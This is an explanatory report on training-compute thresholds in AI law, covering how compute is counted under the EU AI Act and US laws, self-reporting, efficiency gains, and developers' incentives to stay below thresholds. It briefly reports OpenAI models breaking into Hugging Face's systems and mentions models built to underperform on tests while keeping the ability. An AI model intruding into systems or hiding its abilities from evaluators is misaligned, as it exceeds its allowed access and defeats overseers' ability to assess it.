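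Better records can expose a French firm that declares 49 employees but has 55. They don't help when a Japanese carmaker changes a car's actual weight in response to a threshold, because the declared weight is correct. Nor do they help with chips designed to fall just below an export limit, whose declared specifications are also correct.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and only the adversarial variant requires an opponent.

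*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy equals the regulated property plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. If danger and measurement error are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a lorry that scores four points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only two points above average in danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

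*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and target holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Weight may predict road damage well among ordinary lorries, but hauliers often carry the heaviest loads on trailers with many extra axles, which spread the weight. A limit based on ordinary lorries could be badly wrong for these vehicles. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the scale increases.

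*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. For example, if officials use a model of wind speed to choose sites for windmills and build many in one area, the windmills may change the wind enough to make the model wrong.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims reacts to the measure. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The French employers and Japanese carmakers are also examples, because the rules gave them a reason to change the measured quantity.

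When a proxy drifts without any gaming, a regulator can often correct it by collecting new data and revising the threshold. The $10,000 limit for cash reports drifted in this way. Gaming is harder to correct, because past data come from before people had a reason to change the proxy. The regulator then has to verify what people report, close the routes the proxy doesn't count, or find a proxy that is harder to alter.

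The damage also depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law *weak* when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it makes the goal worse. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. A proxy that is usually slightly wrong may therefore be safer than one that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong.

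### Could a vague standard do better?

The town could replace its weight limit with a standard that no lorry may endanger the bridge. Nobody could meet this standard just by removing a few kilos. But officials would have to judge each lorry, and a gamed proxy may still work better than a standard they can't apply.

If 100 dangerous lorries try to cross the bridge and 30 evade the weight limit, the limit stops 70. Under the vague standard, the town's engineer has time to examine only 40 lorries and so can stop at most 40. The limit therefore stops more dangerous lorries as long as fewer than 60 evade it. This comparison assumes that the evaders are no more dangerous than the rest. If they include the few lorries that could bring the bridge down, the number stopped is a poor measure of the bridge's safety.

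Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model partly supports using imperfect proxies, because even with random error, cases that score above a high threshold have, on average, more of the property that matters. Gaming can remove this advantage, but only to the extent that people can change the proxy without changing the property.

Ito and Sallee simulated the cost of achieving the same fuel savings under three rules. The weight-based target cost $1,843 per car, about 30% of which came from carmakers' changes to weight. A single target that every car had to meet cost $3,590, because it required very expensive changes to some cars and none to others. A single target with tradable credits, which let makers of efficient cars sell their surplus to other makers, cost $731. The weight-based target, even though carmakers gamed it, was therefore cheaper than the single target without trading, but much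 more expensive than the one with trading. These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that buyers' tastes did not change, and the comparison did not include a vague standard.

The French legal headcount is closer to that case. Its definition was precise, but the count depended on contracts, working hours and absences that outsiders could not see. In one dispute, the works council's auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. The workers went to court in 2009 over their profit-sharing payments, and France's highest civil court did not accept the works council's figures until 2017.

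A vague rule has an advantage when people can easily change the proxy, which is why the US authorities left "suspicious" undefined for bank reports. But a precise threshold makes evasion easier to find, because people who avoid it tend to cluster near it. Askenazy and colleagues point out that French labour inspectors could have used social security records to identify firms that were concealing that they were above the threshold, but had not done so.

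## How is training compute counted, and which laws depend on the count?

Someone, usually the developer, has to estimate an AI model's training compute, either from the model's design or from the use of its chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods and explain how the Commission applies the thresholds in the AI Act. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. A law firm's note on the website Mondaq gives the year as 2026, which is probably a slip.

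### Estimating from the model's design

For most language models, a developer can use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer first runs the text through the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

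6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's 10^25 threshold for the most advanced models. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, places Meta's Llama-3 70B, a real model of this size, just under 10^25.

The developer counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one example from the guidelines, a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens has a count of about 10 trillion tokens. A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it trains on more tokens. The guidelines give 1.3 × 10^23 operations for a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, and 7.5 × 10^22 for one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

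The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them for each token, so their developers have to count the active parameters instead of the total.

### Estimating from the chips

The other method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of these chips perform

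10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^18 operations per second

They would reach 10^25 in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same cluster could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 18 days.

Outsiders can check the number of chips and the dates more easily than utilisation. If the 10,000 chips had run at 30%, the total after 29 days would be 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A regulator who knew only the size of the cluster and the length of the run could not tell whether the run had crossed the threshold.

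The number format also affects compute estimates based on chip time. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their format, so switching to 8-bit numbers leaves the count for a given model and dataset unchanged, although the chips finish in roughly half the time. A developer who multiplied that shorter time by the 16-bit peak speed would report about half the true figure.

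### What goes into the count

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final *pre-training* run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. For the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, developers must generally add up all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the later training that makes it better at following instructions or solving problems.

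Developers must also count the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material produced by an AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to find those ten.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses an older 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of private text, and keeps a tenth of it for training. Writing text requires only the forward calculation, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations. The table shows how the guidelines apply to this and other hypothetical uses of compute.

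| Use of compute | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text, including the discarded part | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Further training before release | 0.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| An abandoned run that only taught the staff what to avoid | 2.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the older model that wrote the text | 36 × 10^24 | No |

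The model's counted total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although pre-training alone would have left it well below. If the synthetic text had been publicly accessible, the total for the same model would have been 6.8 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

The abandoned run doesn't count because it improved the final model only through lessons people learned from it. If the developer had started the new model from the abandoned model's parameters, the run's compute would count. The older model's training is the largest item in the table, but the Commission excludes it under its rule for *distillation*, a technique in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

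The count can also rise after release. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model. A developer whose model starts below 10^25 must therefore keep adding the compute from later training and notify the Commission if the total will cross the threshold.

### The EU's two thresholds

Under the lower EU threshold, the Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the public consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, because academic and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

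The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an *indicative criterion*, so a model's actual abilities can override it. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even below 10^23. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

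The higher threshold, 10^25, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses *systemic risk*. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The open-source exemption no longer applies.

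The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. In the 10,000-chip example, the Commission should therefore receive notice before the 29-day run is half finished. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

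A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast test results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of the developer's duties under the rule. It will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 and does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A developer just above the threshold should therefore find it easier to win an exemption as the leading models improve.

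The Commission can also *designate* a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A low count alone therefore doesn't exempt a model, but designation depends on someone noticing that the model is unusually capable.

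Either threshold matters only if the Act covers the model, which is uncertain for models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover such models, while Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, holds that internal research models are generally outside its scope.

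The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. On that reading, an internal model that helps run a public chatbot might be covered, while one used only in experiments probably would not be.

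### Modified models

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the modified model's provider, and so responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's pre-training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

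The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, but expects the rule to matter more in future.

If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. For the largest models, this oddly sets a much lower limit for companies that don't know the original figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. A company that knew this figure could use about 1.5 × 10^26 operations to modify Grok-3 before meeting the criterion, while a company that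 didn't would meet it at about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a forty-sixth as many. The higher limit is 15 times the amount at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

### Thresholds in the United States

The US measures start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The 10,000-chip cluster would need almost ten months to perform that many. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was the first to use this threshold. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, so developers probably released no model above the reporting threshold while the order was in force.

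California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have handled modified models differently from the EU, treating a covered model as new after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of how much compute the original had taken.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and an annual revenue threshold of $500 million. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those who, together with their affiliates, also exceed the revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also combines 10^26 operations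 with a revenue test.

The revenue test spares smaller companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it is a second proxy, which measures the size of a company rather than the danger of its model. A new company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a very capable model and stay below $500 million in revenue. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a small company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google.

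The laws also differ in what they count. SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and it covers both the original training run and later modifications, but it doesn't mention generating synthetic data. A developer who uses a lot of compute to generate synthetic data could therefore have a higher count for the same model under the EU's rules, which include that compute, than under SB 53.

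### Who measures, and who checks?

Under all these laws, developers measure their own training compute. The European Commission lets them choose any method if they honestly believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and requires them to document their assumptions. With that margin, a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just over the 10^25 threshold.

Self-reporting worked badly for the French threshold of 50 employees, where inspectors apparently did not check the declarations. The AI Act gives the regulator more means of checking. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to do four things:

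- demand information and documents from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, for which it can demand access;
- require the developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market;
- impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also fine a developer who fails to notify it when required, and can designate the model anyway. Developers who put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

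Evaluating a model helps the AI Office judge its capabilities but reveals less about its training compute. An inspector with a copy of the model can count its parameters but cannot determine from them how many tokens the developer used or how much synthetic data it discarded. To verify the compute count, the AI Office needs training logs, purchase records or, potentially, information from cloud companies.

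It also needs staff to read them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the new powers began.

The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, in late August. In October it was reviewing their replies about safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any firm broke the law, and the Commission did not name the recipients. By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These inquiries concern how companies manage risk, and there is no public sign yet that the Commission has disputed a developer's compute estimate.

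### Is the EU threshold out of date?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. The list ends with models from about mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. Epoch counts a base model once, no matter how many variants anyone builds from it.

The number is uncertain even for that period, because many developers publish too little for anyone to apply either formula. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It calls ten speculative, and eight of those have no compute figure. For some language models, Epoch inferred the compute from scores on standard tests, using models with known compute for comparison. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method gave 1.5 ×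 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

Forecasts agree that the number of models above the thresholds will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that, if past trends continue, about 30 notable models will exceed the higher US threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

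Critics argue that a threshold that covers so many models no longer identifies the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, points out that it reflects the technology of 2023 and reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it. In an interview carried by 聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel said he expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years and doubts that anyone knows how the AI Office will supervise them. Inflation has similarly widened the reach of the $10,000 cash report.

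As critics say, the 10^25 threshold no longer matches the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models at any given time. But a model does not become less dangerous when more advanced ones appear, and better algorithms now let developers build a more capable model with 10^25 operations than they could in 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also have excluded all but two of the 25 models on Epoch's list that had a compute figure. Those two were Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. A higher threshold is therefore easier to justify as a way to focus a small staff on the leading models than as a judgement that the others are safe.

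The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which amends part of a law without a full new legislative procedure. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the Act's dependence on compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU amended the AI Act in July but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Martens was still calling for a review of the 10^25 threshold in September.

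## How well does training compute stand in for risk, and where does it fail?

Whether 10^25 operations is the right threshold depends on how closely training compute tracks danger, which researchers dispute. Heim and Koessler wrote a detailed defence of compute thresholds, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote an influential criticism. Both papers date from mid-2024, just before developers changed how they train their leading models, so both can be checked against later evidence.

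### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds partly by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. If a developer keeps the same design and training method but uses less compute, it gets a less capable model, so staying under the threshold also reduces the danger. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can choose which tests to run, or build a model that does badly on a test but keeps the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders can also check compute more easily, since a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Developers know the figure before training ends, and the cost of a large run keeps most small developers below the threshold.

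The two researchers defend compute only as a first filter, because they think a crude measure should trigger only light duties and later tests should determine the safeguards. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, defends the same two-stage system.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute, a *capability threshold* is something a model can do, and a *risk threshold* is a likelihood and severity of harm. For the town's bridge, these would be a lorry's weight, the strain it causes in a trial crossing, and the estimated chance that the bridge collapses. US aviation uses a risk threshold, under which failures that prevent safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate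 the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. The three researchers therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, and use compute only to select models for closer study.

Objections to compute thresholds matter most when they concern dangerous models that fall below the line, because perhaps nobody will examine those models. When a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some tests and paperwork.

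### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better training methods and new model designs can replace compute. On a public leaderboard of language models, the average of the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

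These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because they compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on many tokens can take a lot of compute to train. They do show that size alone is a poor guide to ability, and that it matters when a model was made.

Hooker also points out that a threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one had safety training. A two-stage system can handle this, since tests would reveal the difference. It works less well for another problem she raises, which is that companies often link several models and give them tools such as search. The whole system may be dangerous even if every model in it is below the threshold.

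Her most basic complaint is that no law justified its threshold. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so she sees no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences. At least one model used six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones.

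Heim and Koessler agree that prediction is hard. Small reductions in a model's error sometimes bring sudden jumps in ability, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. But they see this uncertainty as a reason for a precautionary filter. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, quotes a similar explanation from the European Commission, which set its 10^25 threshold near the most advanced models of the time because nobody understood the abilities of anything larger. That reason is weaker now, because models just above 10^25 are no longer unfamiliar. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by experts from many countries.

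### How quickly does a fixed threshold drift?

Improvements in *algorithmic efficiency* let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. One widely used estimate is that the compute needed fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, although it questions what they measure.

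Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 because that is how much compute it takes to reach some worrying capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after two years it is

10^25 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could now use a ninth of the compute to match a model that originally took 10^25 operations, and so stay far below the threshold. A model trained at the 10^25 threshold would now be as capable as one that would originally have taken 9 × 10^25 operations. To keep covering models with the original capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24.

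Some published rates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. It fitted a line through those that had reached each level of test performance with less compute than any earlier model, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The table applies several published rates to the same example. Its last column divides Heim and Koessler's estimated cost of $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations by the gain in efficiency.

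| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Cost at constant chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | $780,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | $190,000 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | $27,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | $1,900 |

At the 16-fold rate, the model would fall below even the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Real costs would fall faster than the table shows, because chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year.

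The rates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's also includes later training and describes *catch-up*, in which a developer reaches a level that someone else has already reached and may learn from the earlier model. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the version of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong, considers its figures too high but also thinks threefold is too low for catch-up. The catch-up rate is more relevant for a filter that should not miss dangerous models, because a model is just as dangerous if its developer had help from an earlier one.

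The highest rates are still doubtful as forecasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. One example is the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The paper's conference version attributes close to 90% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to improvements of this kind, and concludes that progress for small models was much slower than researchers had assumed. An efficiency gain observed at 10^25 operations may therefore be unavailable at 10^21. This evidence mostly predates the models in MIRI's data, so it casts doubt on the bottom row of the table but does not show that the measured rate was wrong.

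*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also estimated efficiency from test results and found rates higher than, but broadly consistent with, those in earlier work. A yearly fall of somewhat more than threefold is probably a reasonable basis for policy, but the range of estimates is too wide to set a schedule of reductions years in advance.

The growing number of models above the threshold makes the regulator's choice harder. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold to follow capability would add many more, including models from universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler also note that society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, so the threshold need not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability, and might even rise.

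### GPT-5 and the change in training methods

Until 2025, each new version of OpenAI's GPT series had taken more compute to train than the last. GPT-5 probably broke that pattern, which makes it a test of how well training compute predicts capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm it.

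Ho and colleagues' capability scale helps show how large the exception is. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model, without using training compute. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 was therefore larger than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4, even though GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

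Epoch AI attributes this to better *post-training*, the work that follows pre-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by training models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods would match spending $200 million and $2 million with the older ones.

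Pre-training compute still seems to predict capability fairly well among models built by similar methods, but much less well when the methods differ. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post, fitted a trend to the compute and test scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. It found that GPT-4.5, with an estimated ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicted.

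When compute is used as a first filter, misranking a model's risk matters only if it puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. The more worrying cases are strong models that fall clearly below it. A comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. The usual formula gives a similar figure of 3.3 × 10^24 for the DeepSeek model, based on 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Later training and private synthetic data could raise the EU's count, but it would have to triple to reach the threshold. Strong general performance does not prove that either model could cause large-scale harm, but a regulator who relied on compute alone would have no reason to check.

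The change also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. The EU's count includes post-training, so it handles this change better.

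Even the broader count leaves out most of the work that produces efficient methods. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of its 2024 compute went to experiments. Those experiments can reduce the compute needed for the final run, and so lower the figure that the law uses.

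### Compute used after training

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it does more work on each one. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a programming problem, and that its attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the correct answer, for example by running the program. A model can also write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Neither technique adds to training compute.

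Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. It notes that the EU's threshold and the revoked US order attach no duties to inference compute. The EU does count inference that generates private training data, but not inference that answers users' questions. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites an older estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

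Improving accuracy through extra inference quickly becomes expensive. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) presents a mathematical model that reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, where accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes another tenfold increase, or 100 times the original compute per question. A company could seldom afford that for millions of users, but someone who needs only one dangerous answer might be able to.

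Heim and Koessler expect such gains to leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged, because larger models benefit too, sometimes more. If so, a regulator could allow for the gains by setting the threshold lower. But the gains also mean that a model has no fixed level of capability. The same model may be harmless when a user asks it one question and dangerous when another user connects it to tools, gives it a memory and runs it for days. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful for initial screening but cannot be used to regulate what happens after training.

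### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation lets a new model acquire some of an older model's abilities without repeating the training that produced them. The EU's count leaves out the older model's training, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations can fall well below the 10^25 threshold even if some of its abilities come from a model trained with 10^26, ten times the threshold.

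Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that distillation and the reuse of existing models can produce comparable capability below a compute threshold. It adds that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it.

A compute threshold still has some value for distilled models. A distilled model needs a more capable one to learn from, and the developer of that first model will usually have crossed the threshold, notified the regulator and tested for dangers. The regulator therefore gets a warning before distilled versions spread. That warning may be short, because Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. The threshold gives governments time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it can't confine that capability to the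 developers it covers.

### Do developers stay below the thresholds on purpose?

Hooker warns that developers could manipulate a poorly specified count of training compute, and Cohere predicts that thresholds could reward developers for gaming them. Neither reports that any developer has done so. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers who avoid a compute threshold give up capability, but this argument is weakest for models planned just above the threshold. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a developer who had planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations and stops just short of 10^25 gives up only about 8% of the improvement that a tenfold increase would bring, while one who had planned to use 10^26 gives up all of it. The developers who cut compute to avoid the threshold should therefore mainly be those who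 had planned to exceed it slightly, much as the French rule mattered most to firms that wanted slightly more than 49 employees. This would do little harm, since the resulting models really would be slightly weaker. A developer who kept the capability but shifted the work to activities outside the count would defeat the rule's purpose, and even an accurate count would not reveal it.

A test for bunching would need four things:

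- compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold, all counted in the same way;
- enough models near the threshold to show a heap;
- an estimate of how many models would be there without the law;
- a way to rule out other reasons for the heap.

Ito and Sallee had official weights for every new Japanese car model and could sort them into 10 kg bands. For AI models, outsiders often have only Epoch AI's estimates. The estimates it infers from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations as low as about 4 × 10^24 or as high as about 2 × 10^25, so a cluster of models just below the threshold would appear spread across both sides of it. The Commission can get better data, but developers have to notify it only about models above the threshold. It would have to ask for the figures for models just below, and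 even figures reported in good faith could be off by 30%.

Forecasts of model numbers could serve as a baseline for detecting avoidance. If far fewer models appeared just above 10^25 operations than past trends imply, that would be consistent with avoidance, but also with a general change in training methods like the one behind GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations to pre-train if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI was alarmed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI likewise attributes GPT-5's lower compute to competition and lack of time, and doesn't mention regulation.

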